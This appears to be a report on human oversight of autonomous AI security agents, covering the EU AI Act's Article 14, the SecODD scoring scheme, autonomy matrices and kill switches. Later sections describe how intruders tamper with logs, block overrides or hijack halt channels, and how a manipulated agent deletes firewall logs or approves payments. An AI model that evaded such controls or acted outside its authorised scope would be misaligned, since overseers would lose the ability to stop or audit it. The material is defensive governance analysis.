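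Evidence from other fields supports this less directly. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three X-ray experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. These figures show that one supervisor may notice few of the errors, but they do not prove automation bias, because the agents caught other errors themselves and there was no comparison group.

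In a real SOC, well-founded trust can be hard to tell from complacency. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes analysts who at first checked everything that an AI assistant called CyberAlly suggested. As it proved accurate, they began to intervene only when necessary. The researchers consider this trust well founded, and it may have been, but Patriot crews also relaxed after their system had performed well in an earlier war. To tell the difference, the SOC would have to measure how many of the assistant's mistakes its analysts still catch.

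### Four conditions for real oversight

The failures of 2003 and the experiments on analysts suggest that human approval counts as oversight only if the organisation ensures that the reviewer has enough time to judge the case, information that doesn't all come from the machine under review, the competence to do the task without the machine, and the authority to change the outcome. These conditions overlap with the 2024 account of the qualities an effective overseer needs, but they describe what the employer must supply.

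| Condition | Tornado crew | Officer in the F-18 case | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About one minute | No time between the order and the launch, and little afterwards | Adequate in the trial, but seconds per alert in a SOC that tries to read everything |
| Independent information | Little, with equipment and codes missing | Disputed between the Army's board and Hawley | Full email files in the trial, but the agent's verdict came with them |
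| Competence | Trained, but not to spot false alarms | Did not realise that "ready" meant "fire" | Without AI, wrongly flagged 35% of ordinary harmless emails |
| Authority | Could hold fire | Could order the missile stopped | Final say in the trial, but perhaps no right to undo an action at work |

Authority was the condition the missile crews met most clearly, but it did not help them. An organisation chart also shows authority more clearly than the other conditions, which may be why people so easily mistake oversight in name only for real oversight. Analysts can also lack authority. A night-shift analyst, for example, probably can't release a user whom Defender has wrongly contained.

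All four conditions have to hold for the same decision. Ten minutes would have helped the missile crew in the Tornado case because the aircraft's path would have changed in that time, giving them new evidence. The same ten minutes would help an analyst much less if the record contained only "high risk".

Ghanem suggests several ways to check whether reviewers meet such conditions, including planting known errors and counting how many they catch. It takes less work to track how often reviewers disagree with the machine, and a very low rate is a warning sign. If 2% of a tool's proposed actions are wrong and an analyst approves all 500 proposals in a month, about 10 of those approvals were probably mistakes. In Ghanem's view, such an analyst isn't reviewing the proposals, even if the process document describes the work as review.

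### The case for fewer approvals

One response to this evidence is to improve each approval, and another is to ask for far fewer. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from the Black Hat security conference, reports that companies will soon deploy thousands of agents and that keeping a human in the loop isn't always advisable. Army officers who want faster defences also worry about delay.

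The Patriot case also supports this side. After the F-18's loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that authorisation, so the rule in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", Hawley writes. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas. Hawley criticises automatic mode but accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, in which operators who insisted on controlling each launch could be overwhelmed.

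Ghanem argues more generally that approving every action at high volume makes people complacent, so they catch fewer errors than they would by carefully auditing a sample of actions the tool had taken within firm limits. In this argument, the tool's freedom to act depends on how much harm a wrong action does, how quickly staff can undo it, how long a competent review takes compared with the time available, whether an independent check exists, and how easily an attacker can influence the tool's inputs.

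| Who decides | When Ghanem would allow it |
|---|---|
| The tool, with people informed afterwards or not at all | Undoing is automatic and fast, possible harm is low, a good independent check exists and attackers have little influence |
| The tool within preset limits, with a live veto and an audit of samples | There is too little time for review, and the action is either quick to undo or independently checked; or only one of the conditions in the row above is missing |
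| A person, who approves each action | Possible harm is high or undoing is hard, and there is time for an informed review |
| A person, with the tool only advising | No good independent check exists, and either possible harm is high or attackers could shape the inputs |

People would always decide some matters, such as changing the tool's limits, retraining its model or turning off a control.

Read literally, the second row lets a tool take an action that nobody can undo, such as wiping a server, as long as time is short and an independent check exists. But elsewhere Ghanem writes that an action within the limits must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. This stricter rule is safer, because an independent check can also be wrong.

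### What a sample can catch

No experiment has yet compared sampled audits with approval of every action in a SOC. Ghanem presents the claim as a hypothesis that would be refuted if reviewers kept catching errors at the same rate as the volume rose. Parasuraman and Manzey's findings on complacency support it indirectly. The Microsoft trial shows that a machine's verdict can weaken a reviewer's judgement, but each person reviewed only 25 emails, so it did not test how people review after a thousand approvals in a day. Ghanem also cites the success of DARPA's 2025 contest as a reason to allow more autonomy, although the machines in that contest worked on copies of software and faced no attackers.

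Suppose a tool takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them wrong, and one analyst has eight hours to supervise it. An analyst who must approve every action has about 29 seconds for each, compared with almost 10 minutes for each action in a random audit of 50. If the audit catches 90% of the errors in its sample, it will find an average of 0.45 errors a day, or 4.5% of the total. The analyst who must approve every action would find more by catching just one of the 10.

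When errors are unrelated to one another, reviewing a sample of actions catches more of them than having a person approve every action only if that person has almost stopped checking. In the Microsoft trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught roughly half of its planted errors. That rate would have to fall below 5% before reviewing a 5% sample caught more.

The result changes if the errors have a common cause. Suppose all 10 wrong actions each day come from one rule that disables the accounts of travelling employees. The audit has a 37% chance of catching at least one on the first day and a 90% chance within five days. Once the analyst finds one, the SOC can correct the rule, search the log for similar cases and restore all the accounts. A tired analyst who rejects one of these actions in a 29-second review may never notice the pattern.

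Five days is a long time to be locked out of an account, however, and some of the 50 affected employees would presumably have complained sooner. Sampling therefore works best for actions that staff can fully undo, and alongside a quick way for employees to report mistakes. It protects poorly against a single disastrous action, which a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing. Auditors could sample risky actions more often than routine ones, but they would still find a wiped server too late to prevent the damage.

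A SOC can combine the two methods. If 20 of the 1,000 daily actions are hard to undo, an analyst could spend 12 minutes on each of those before the tool acts, and record a judgement before seeing the tool's recommendation. That takes four hours and leaves the other four for auditing 25 of the remaining 980. This fails if all 20 arrive in the same half hour, as they might during an attack, so the SOC would need more staff on call or a rule that the tool waits for the analyst.

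Fewer approvals also mean less practice, and an analyst who no longer handles ordinary cases may not recognise an unusual one. Hawley reports that Patriot operators moved to other jobs before they had become truly proficient. Ghanem recommends scheduling regular work without the machine. For a SOC, this would mean paying analysts to investigate alerts that its software could have closed in seconds.

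## The EU AI Act's oversight rule and its exceptions for defence and cybersecurity

Organisations can usually choose how closely their staff supervise security tools. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), comes closer than any other law to making good supervision compulsory. Its Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Companies that break this rule risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But most defensive security tools fall outside Article 14, and its duties don't start until December 2027.

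### What Article 14 requires

Human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights while people use the system, according to the European Commission's official online copy of *Article 14*. The maker must enable the people in charge of oversight to do five things, each "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing an AI system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice problems. For a containment tool, an analyst might need to know that it often mistakes business travel for a stolen password, and to see immediately if it starts isolating ten times as many computers as usual.

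The maker must also enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of automation bias. This is probably the weakest clause, because being aware of the bias doesn't prevent it, as Microsoft's phishing trial showed. A warning in the manual might satisfy the wording without helping anyone catch more mistakes.

The clause on interpreting output is more useful, because the maker would presumably have to show which signals led to each decision.

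The Act requires that overseers be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. This covers override and part of rollback, which is more than the Pentagon's principle covers. But the Act's examples of output are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and reversing these doesn't clearly include repairing their effects. If a system disables an account, reversing that decision means re-enabling the account, but it may not include rerunning a sales report that stopped when the account was disabled.

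Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. A safe state is hard to define for a security tool. If an operator stops a tool that has just isolated 40 servers, releasing them might let an intruder spread, while leaving them isolated might keep a hospital offline. The maker has to choose one and tell the user which.

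Article 14 sets no deadline for any of this. A regulator could argue that a stop button that takes an hour to work isn't effective oversight, but it's much easier to test whether a kill switch works within seconds, as the Army requested.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act has no similar rule for tools that lock people out of their accounts.

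### What the maker and the user each have to do

The maker, which the Act calls the "provider", must do most of the work. Before selling the system, it must build in oversight measures, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

Users, or "deployers", have lighter duties than makers. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), users must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it when certain risks arise, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If these rules covered the Singapore case, the tool's maker would have to provide a way to restore the account, and the firm would have to give someone the authority to use it.

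Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't oblige users to put the maker's oversight measures into practice. That is debatable, because users must follow the maker's instructions, and those instructions have to describe the measures. Still, a firm without a night shift might try to ignore an instruction to review every isolation within 15 minutes, and it isn't clear that a regulator would win the dispute.

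Makers also mostly assess their own compliance, and outside assessors check it only in limited circumstances. Technical standards are supposed to make the duties more concrete, but they may leave much unspecified. For instance, the accuracy standard describes how to measure accuracy but not how accurate a system has to be. A standard for stop buttons could likewise leave out how fast they must work.

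### The defence exclusion and NATO's principle

The Act does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 2*. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it also covers a tool that a private contractor uses to defend an army's network. If the army later lends the tool to a civilian hospital, the exclusion no longer covers that use. Lawmakers justified the exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI, according to the firm's copy of *Recital 24*.

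The boundary is harder to draw for national security. According to a commentary on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, national security is difficult to separate in practice from public security, which the Act does cover. An interior ministry might use one tool to protect both its intelligence service and its passport office.

NATO's principle of governability applies to the military systems that the Act leaves out. The allies adopted it in their 2021 AI strategy and kept it in the 2024 revision. It closely follows the Pentagon's wording, but adds that AI should allow appropriate interaction between people and machines. Unlike Article 14, it includes nothing about reversing what the system has done. It is a political commitment, so no regulator can fine an army for ignoring it. Each ally has to turn the principle into its own orders, contracts and tests.

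### Why most security tools are not "high-risk"

Outside defence, Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and policing, and AI in certain products already subject to EU safety laws. The listed use closest to network defence is as a "safety component" in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. But *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, states that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components.

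The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, apply the cybersecurity exception broadly. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, as a fire alarm controller in a data centre does. The draft's examples of exempt tools include an AI honeypot, a decoy computer that attracts intruders, even if it neutralises threats in real time. The infrastructure rule also applies only to organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical.

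How independently a tool acts has almost no effect on whether the Act classifies it as high-risk. The European Commission explains that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and that a maker can't avoid the high-risk rules by requiring a person's approval. Otherwise, a maker could avoid the duty to provide real oversight by adding oversight in name only. But classifying by purpose also means that a program that helps a recruiter rank job applicants can be high-risk while a tool that disables hundreds of accounts by itself is not.

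The exception is limited in regulated products. According to the European Commission, a cybersecurity component in such a product can count as a safety component if its failure, including a false positive, could endanger people or property. Suppose software in a hospital's infusion pump responds to a suspected attack by cutting the pump's connection, which stops the medicine. That software could be high-risk if the pump needs an outside safety assessment before sale.

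### One containment tool in three organisations

Suppose a company sells the same tool, which isolates computers and disables accounts, to a European army, a power company and an online shop.

| Where the tool runs | Does Article 14 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The army's network | No | The army uses it exclusively for defence |
| The power company's office network | No | It serves only cybersecurity |
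| The power company's control network, where it can also shut down equipment to prevent physical harm | Yes, if the state has identified the company as critical | It has a safety function as well |
| The online shop | No | The shop's use is not on the high-risk list |

The hardest case is a tool that runs on the grid's control network but only contains intruders, which falls between the two rows for the power company. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, places cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks outside the high-risk rules, but the tool in that example only alerts staff and works independently of the systems that control the grid. A containment tool could cut off one of those systems by mistake. The honeypot isn't a close match either, because blocking an intruder on a decoy doesn't disconnect anything the company needs.

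The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. The tool could conceivably do that by wrongly isolating a control server, for example if this caused a blackout. The recital and the draft guidelines both suggest that the tool isn't a safety component, so the company could probably treat it as exempt. But recitals and guidelines explain the law without overriding it, and a court might disagree. If it did, the Act would treat the same kind of mistake alike in an infusion pump and a power grid, which seems more sensible than covering only the pump.

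The maker partly influences how the tool is classified, since it defines the tool's intended purpose in its manuals and sales material. Advertising that the tool will "stop intruders" suggests a cybersecurity tool, while advertising that it will "prevent dangerous grid failures" suggests a safety function. The maker can't avoid the rules by splitting the product in two, because the European Commission would assess a containment agent and a shutdown program as one system if they work together for a high-risk purpose.

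The shop and the power company have one duty under the Act even where Article 14 doesn't apply. They must take measures to support "AI literacy", meaning staff who work with AI should understand it, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. They can also ask for more than the law requires. For example, the power company could put Article 14's requirements in its contract with the maker and add a time limit for restoring a server.

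### When the duties start

The main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a month beforehand because the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk system | New starting date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as the infusion pump | 2 August 2028 |

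The rules exempt systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so if the maker sells one copy of its grid tool in November 2027, the copies it sells in 2029 can be exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This arrangement suits a machine that stays the same for years better than it suits security software, whose maker might release new detection rules every day and retrain the model every month. No single update may look like a significant change, but after two years the tool could behave quite differently from the version that qualified for the exemption.

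### Stop buttons for fast agents

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 can work for AI agents, because they think it assumes that people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can stop or reverse it. That assumption is realistic for a program that recommends refusing a loan, because a bank employee can read the recommendation and overrule it. But an agent on a company's network might take one action a second. If an analyst needs five minutes to notice a problem, the agent will have taken 300 actions by then.

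They raise two more specific problems. A kill switch that reacts to certain events works only if somebody has predicted those events, which is difficult when an agent keeps meeting new situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and after an irreversible action there may not be one.

The point about kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones, because a person who notices a fault can press a stop button without having predicted it. The points about speed and irreversible actions are harder to answer, and adding more stop buttons wouldn't help much with either.

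Article 14 does leave room for people to do much of the overseeing beforehand, by setting the agent's authorised scope, because makers may build in oversight measures that match the system's autonomy. Suppose the power company lets its agent isolate at most 20 computers an hour and forbids it to delete anything. When the analyst notices the problem after five minutes, at most 20 computers need to be reconnected, and the agent has deleted no data.

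Setting limits also takes foresight, though less of it, because the company has to decide which actions it can tolerate but doesn't have to predict every reason the agent might take them. It can still overlook harmful combinations of permitted actions. For example, the agent could isolate a control server and its backup, using only 2 of its 20 permitted isolations, and leave the operators unable to see part of the grid.

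Limits don't replace the other duties, since overseers must still be able to intervene while the system runs. The "or" in "disregard, override or reverse" may allow a maker to comply by letting a person refuse an irreversible action, such as a deletion, before it happens. The agent would then have to wait, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that oversight can cancel out the benefit of using an agent. But if only 5 of its 300 actions are deletions, the other 295 can go ahead without waiting unless they depend on one of the five.

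The maker may also struggle to explain why its agent isolated a particular server. Many security companies build agents on another developer's language model, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act doesn't make those developers disclose enough for detailed oversight. The maker can still enforce the limit of 20 an hour with separate software.

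## SecODD and other proposals for testing governability

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight but sets no deadline for stopping a system or undoing its actions. Official advice on AI agents can omit deadlines too. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, calls for kill switches and rollback that "restore the last known safe state". In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, advised organisations to make sure people can review, audit and, where necessary, reverse what AI agents do. The directorate gave no thresholds, so two auditors could inspect the same tool and reach opposite conclusions.

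In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) try to turn such advice into checks that a tool passes or fails. They borrow their central idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, where a car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. SecODD defines a similar set for defensive agents and adds rules on override, evidence, recovery and responsibility.

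The researchers acknowledge that the comparison has limits. A car has one driver's seat, but in a SOC the employer authorises the agent, a supervisor watches it, and the AI company, the playbook supplier and the cloud provider each control some of what it does. A mistake can also harm several organisations. Bad weather can interfere with a car's sensors, but an intruder studies a security tool and deliberately tries to fool it.

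### Scope as a set of combinations

Kang and colleagues define the authorised scope as

ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P

A stands for the kinds of asset, T for the time windows, D for the levels of data sensitivity and P for the defensive actions. The product A × T × D × P contains every combination of the four, and the authorised scope is the set of combinations that the organisation permits.

Four separate lists would be too crude. A firm may want its tool to isolate office laptops at any hour, but the booking server only at night. If the firm lists both machines, both times of day and isolation as permitted, the tool could also isolate the booking server at noon. Permitting specific combinations avoids this, but there are many to decide on. The paper names seven kinds of response, from observing to changing security policy, so a firm with four kinds of asset, three time windows and three levels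 of sensitivity has 252 combinations (4 × 3 × 3 × 7). A few general rules would probably settle most of them.

The paper gives an example for a company's SOC.

| Dimension | Authorised | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside live services, test accounts | Access roles for live systems, services that customers use |
| Time | Normal supervised operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes |
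| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Actions | Observe, alert, slow down traffic, isolate one computer | Revoke credentials across the company, change policies that affect several organisations |

Two people together can override "forbidden" in some cases, by approving isolation or revocation for the assets in the right-hand column. If information about planned maintenance is missing or out of date, the agent may only give advice.

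The agent's scope can also grow in an emergency. Strong signs of ransomware, together with a fresh attestation (typically a cryptographic proof that software is unmodified), may temporarily allow the agent to isolate a live server. As with the Army's risk continuum, an intruder could widen the agent's powers by faking those signs.

None of the four dimensions limits the number of actions. A tool that may isolate office laptops during working hours can isolate 5,000 of them in a minute and stay within scope. Kang and colleagues identify the lack of such a limit as a fault in one of their scenarios, but they don't add a limit to the definition. A firm would have to set its own, like the limit of ten accounts an hour in the Singapore example.

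### Four states of control

Besides a scope, each agent has a control state, which determines how much it may do alone.

- In the advisory state, the agent proposes a playbook and a person decides whether to run it.
- In the reversible state, it acts alone, provided that staff can roll back the action within a set time. Quarantining one computer for a few minutes is the paper's example.
- In the high-impact state, it takes more serious actions that the organisation authorised in advance, and a person must review them afterwards. An example is freezing the account under which a critical program runs.
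- In the halt state, the agent stops and keeps only minimal authority.

The paper lists alarms, overrides, requests for a person to take over and failed update checks as triggers that can move the agent from one state to another, but it doesn't specify which state each trigger leads to.

The high-impact state is the hardest to interpret. If a person reviews the most serious actions only afterwards, the review comes too late for any that staff can't undo. But elsewhere the researchers require two people to approve high-impact actions that affect identities, customer-facing systems or policies shared between organisations, which covers much of the drastic containment a SOC might want. They don't make clear whether the two people must judge each case or could give a standing approval weeks ahead, which would let the agent act at once.

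### The chance of a timely override

Kang and colleagues turn human oversight into a number, the intervention probability:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[a qualified person overrides within τ | state s, time t]

In the formula, τ (tau) is a time limit the organisation sets. The formula gives the chance that a qualified person can override the agent within that limit, given the agent's control state and the time. A SOC would estimate this chance from records of how quickly staff responded, whether the override channels worked and who was on call.

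Suppose, with invented data, that the British firm sets a ten-minute limit for overrides and runs 50 drills. In each drill, the tool moves to disable a harmless test account, and the analyst on duty has to cancel the decision. If 45 of the 50 overrides arrive in time, the estimated intervention probability is 45/50, or 90%. With so few drills, the true figure could plausibly be between about 79% and 96%.

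The average can also hide poor performance at night. If all 30 daytime drills succeeded but only 15 of the 20 night drills did, the probability of success at 3 a.m., when the employee in Singapore depends on the night shift, is 0.75.

### From drill results to accountability

After an incident, the intervention probability becomes one of three terms in a formula for what the researchers call accountability intensity:

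L = α·[action outside scope] + β·(1 − P_int) + γ·[safe harbour violated]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it isn't. Whoever sets the policy chooses the weights α, β and γ, which determine how much each kind of failure counts. A higher L means more accountability falls on the organisation that deployed the tool. L is a guide for investigators and doesn't calculate damages.

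The "safe harbour" in the last term is a set of seven conditions that the organisation can meet as evidence that it took due care, though meeting them gives no legal immunity. The organisation must have a written scope with a list of forbidden actions, human approval and review of high-impact actions within the time limit, independent testing, logs that reveal tampering, prompt safety updates and regular rehearsals of override and rollback. It must also report incidents to a registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

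With invented weights of 0.5 for α, 0.3 for β and 0.2 for γ, the firm's intervention probability of 0.9 gives these results:

| What happened | Scope term | Override term | Safe harbour term | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action inside the scope, all conditions met | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Action outside the scope, all conditions met | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Action outside the scope, a condition broken | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.73 |

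Leaving the scope raises L from 0.03 to 0.53, although the staff are just as quick in both cases. If the tool took an action on the forbidden list, the firm would also lose its safe harbour, which would raise L to 0.73.

The firm might not get the 0.03 even inside its scope. By default, the paper's audit requires 95% of overrides to arrive within the time limit, but only 90% of the firm's did. If the investigators treat that as a serious breach of the safe harbour, L rises to 0.23 and slow overrides count twice, through both β and γ.

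A firm can also lower its score by declaring a wider scope, because an action inside the scope never triggers the first term. Independent testing is supposed to prevent this, but the tester checks how the agent behaves within the scope the firm has declared. The formula has no term for the size of the damage, so L can be the same whether the tool wrongly disabled one account or ten thousand.

### Four engineering requirements

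The formula needs evidence, so Kang and colleagues set four requirements for the tool and the SOC around it.

| Requirement | What an auditor measures | Default for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs that the agent can't rewrite | Share of the required records available after an incident | At least 95% |
| Human intervention in time | Delay before an override | 95% of overrides within the limit, with two recorded approvals for high-impact actions |
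| Rollback and recovery | Share of rehearsals that succeed, and time needed to reach a safe state | Staff have rehearsed the rollback or a limited fallback |
| Safe halt | Whether two independent channels can each stop the agent and reduce its authority | No separate result in the paper's scenarios |

For the first requirement, the log must hold the alerts the agent received, its confidence scores, its commands, any overrides, and the versions of the model, prompts and playbooks it used. An investigator could then tell whether a faulty update caused a wrong isolation. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. For high-impact agents, the researchers recommend a one-way channel to the log, such as a data diode, which lets data flow out but not back. The 95% threshold is less reassuring, because a log can pass with 19 of the 20 records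 an investigation needs, and the missing one could be the command that caused the outage.

Kang and colleagues write that "a dashboard is not oversight" unless a qualified person can understand the action and override it in time. The screen must show which assets the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, what the playbook will do and whether staff can roll it back. Defender's customers can't see how its classifier decided to contain a user, so they would lack some of this information.

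The rule on rollback may be the most useful part of the proposal. If a rehearsal fails or recovery takes longer than planned, the agent loses its authority to act alone until staff have tested the rollback again. This would give companies a reason to test undo functions that nobody has tried. The operator must also have at least two independent ways to stop the agent, and stopping it must not give an intruder a new way in.

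### Two failures audited on paper

The researchers apply these checks to two imagined failures. In the first, an agent in the reversible state detects software renaming files in bulk on an important server, which is typical of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes an account that a program uses. But the renaming was part of an approved data migration, and customers lose a service.

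The mistaken isolation passes three of the four checks, because the logs are complete enough, people could override it in time and the rollback works. It fails the scope check because the declared scope didn't account for the migration. Most of the responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the agent, which hadn't connected it to the calendar of planned changes. The supplier and the infrastructure provider share some of it. In future, if that calendar is missing, the agent may advise but not act, and it needs two independent signs of ransomware before it contains a server.

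The classification is doubtful, however, because freezing a program's account on a critical system is the paper's example of a high-impact action, yet the agent did it in the reversible state. If the auditors had classed the freeze as high-impact, they would have needed to find two recorded approvals, and the check on human intervention might have failed too.

In the second scenario, maintenance causes a company's clocks to drift. Many staff sign in with short codes that a phone and a server each calculate from the current time, so the codes stop matching and sign-ins fail. An agent in the high-impact state mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the company.

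The mass lockout fails on scope, because the declared scope doesn't cover clock drift during maintenance. It also fails on human intervention, because the agent alerted people only after it had acted. The agent loses its high-impact authority, and agents no longer have the power to revoke everyone's credentials by default. A SOC supervisor and the person responsible for identity systems must now both approve any high-impact action on accounts. During maintenance, the agent must stop or give advice, and the SOC can use milder measures, such as slowing sign-ins or asking for an extra identity check.

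Like the tool in the Singapore case, both agents lacked the information that would have shown that what they detected was harmless. A precise scope doesn't help if the agent receives no notice that maintenance has started.

### Chosen thresholds and easy drills

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from reasoning through the two scenarios, not from measurements in a working SOC. The mistaken isolation passes the rollback check because the researchers assumed the rollback works. The exercise shows that the checks can distinguish between kinds of failure, but not that SOCs using SecODD have fewer outages. The researchers say the thresholds and weights need calibrating with real data, including results from override drills and records of agents that ran without the power to act.

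Until then, each operator can choose thresholds that suit it. If the British firm extends its limit from ten minutes to thirty, all 50 overrides might arrive in time, which would raise its intervention probability from 0.9 to 1 without anyone working faster. A regulator or customer could prevent this by basing the limit on how soon a mistaken action would cause harm. For example, if a hospital can manage without its patient records for five minutes, τ for isolating the server that holds them should be less than five minutes.

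Drills can also make a SOC look better prepared than it is, because an analyst in a drill usually deals with one problem at a time. Suppose each override takes eight minutes and the limit is ten. If two mistakes happen at once and only one analyst is on duty, the second override is finished after 16 minutes, so the success rate falls from 100% to 50%.

People in a drill also tend to know that the tool has made a mistake, but in real work they first have to notice it. If analysts notice half of the tool's mistakes and override 90% of those in time, they stop only 45% of all mistakes. A drill like the firm's mostly tests time and authority, two of the four conditions for real oversight, and is a weaker test of the other two, information and competence. Planting errors among ordinary cases without warning, as Ghanem suggests, would test all four.

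Rollback rehearsals have a similar weakness. Staff who practise on a running computer learn little about recovering one that can't start, which was the main problem in the CrowdStrike outage.

### Attacks on the logs and the override channels

An intruder has good reasons to attack the controls themselves. Changing the log can hide a break-in or make an innocent employee look guilty. Blocking the override lets a wrong action continue, and taking over the halt channel lets the intruder turn off the defence.

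The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence partners, gives an example of how easily an agent could destroy evidence. A company gives an agent wide access so that it can install updates. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that any request to delete a log require a person's approval.

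SecODD's one-way channel would protect the copy of the log that had already left the network, but it can't ensure that the log is complete. The Five Eyes guidance describes an attacker who gains control through a minor tool that a trusted agent uses, and then has the agent approve payments. The log correctly shows that the agent approved them, so nothing looks wrong. An investigator would also need to know who or what had prompted the agent.

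Logs may also disappear before anyone looks for them. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. In such a case, the records of the break-in are gone even if the SOC protected them carefully.

Rollback and override depend on other systems that attackers now target. Drawing on investigations by Mandiant, Google's security company, Kutscher reports that ransomware groups in 2025 went after backups, identity services and the systems that manage virtual machines. Staff may have nothing to restore if the backups are gone, and may be unable to sign in to override the agent if the identity service is down. Kutscher recommends keeping backups separate from a company's main directory of accounts, in storage that nobody can alter.

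Attackers also target the software that staff use to manage computers. After an attack on the medical technology company Stryker in March 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cyber security agency, warned organisations about the misuse of this legitimate software and advised them to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions, such as wiping devices. With this rule in place, an intruder who has stolen one administrator's account can't wipe a company's laptops with that account alone.

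A two-person rule could be harmful for a kill switch, because the operator would have to find a colleague while the agent keeps isolating servers. SecODD instead gives the operator two independent channels for stopping the agent. If each works 95% of the time and they fail independently, both fail only 0.25% of the time. But if both rely on the same sign-in service, an outage of that service disables both. The second channel also gives an attacker another way to turn off the agent. One compromise would be to let a single person pause the agent for 15 minutes and require a second person to confirm anything longer.

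### Permissions that expire

A small SOC may not have the staff to run 50 drills or maintain a one-way log. The Security Autonomy Matrix takes much less work. Security specialist Lenny Zeltser published it in August 2026 and described it in an article for SANS. The matrix is a table with a row for each job in which an AI agent could make a serious mistake, and a SOC can begin with two or three rows.

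Zeltser divides an agent's actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. Each class gets one of five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, "manual", a person does all the work. An "advisory" agent makes recommendations, a "supervised" one needs approval for each action, a "conditional" one acts within set limits, and an "independent" one acts alone, with a person checking afterwards. An agent that removes phishing emails could therefore read mailboxes independently but need approval for every deletion. If it quarantines emails instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore any legitimate ones, so the agent can handle routine removals alone.

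Each row also lists the person who answers for the agent, the remaining risk, the events that reopen the decision and an expiry date. For example, the phishing agent might lose some of its autonomy if it wrongly removes two messages in a quarter. A significant change to the model also reopens the decision, because the agent qualified for its permissions with the old model. If nobody renews a row before it expires, any permission above "supervised" drops to that level.

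Expiry helps when people forget about permissions they have granted, a problem SecODD handles less directly. The documented steps for Defender's exclusions, for example, don't include an end date. But expiry can also lead to oversight in name only. Suppose an agent isolates 200 computers a day without approval, and its permission lapses over a holiday. The analysts on duty then have 200 extra requests a day to review and may start approving them without reading them.

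The trigger for reducing autonomy also needs to account for how many messages the agent removed. Two wrong removals in a quarter are alarming out of 100 but excellent out of 100,000. The trigger also counts only mistakes that somebody noticed, so an agent could keep its autonomy because nobody checked its work. The matrix lists who should be able to override an agent, but it doesn't measure whether they can do so in time. SecODD's drills could test this for the few rows where a mistake would be serious.

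### A check outside the model

A written limit doesn't stop an agent unless something enforces it. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes a separate layer that checks, just before each action, whether the agent has the authority to take it. The proposal is Oktenli's, not West Point's, and the article includes no test results.

The layer sits outside the AI model, so an attacker who manipulates the model can't manipulate the layer in the same way. Hardware that the agent doesn't control could protect the layer further. The layer can allow an action, hand the decision to a person, hold the action or abort it. How much the agent may do alone depends on what the action affects. For a serious action, the layer waits a limited time for a person's authorisation and cancels the action if none arrives.

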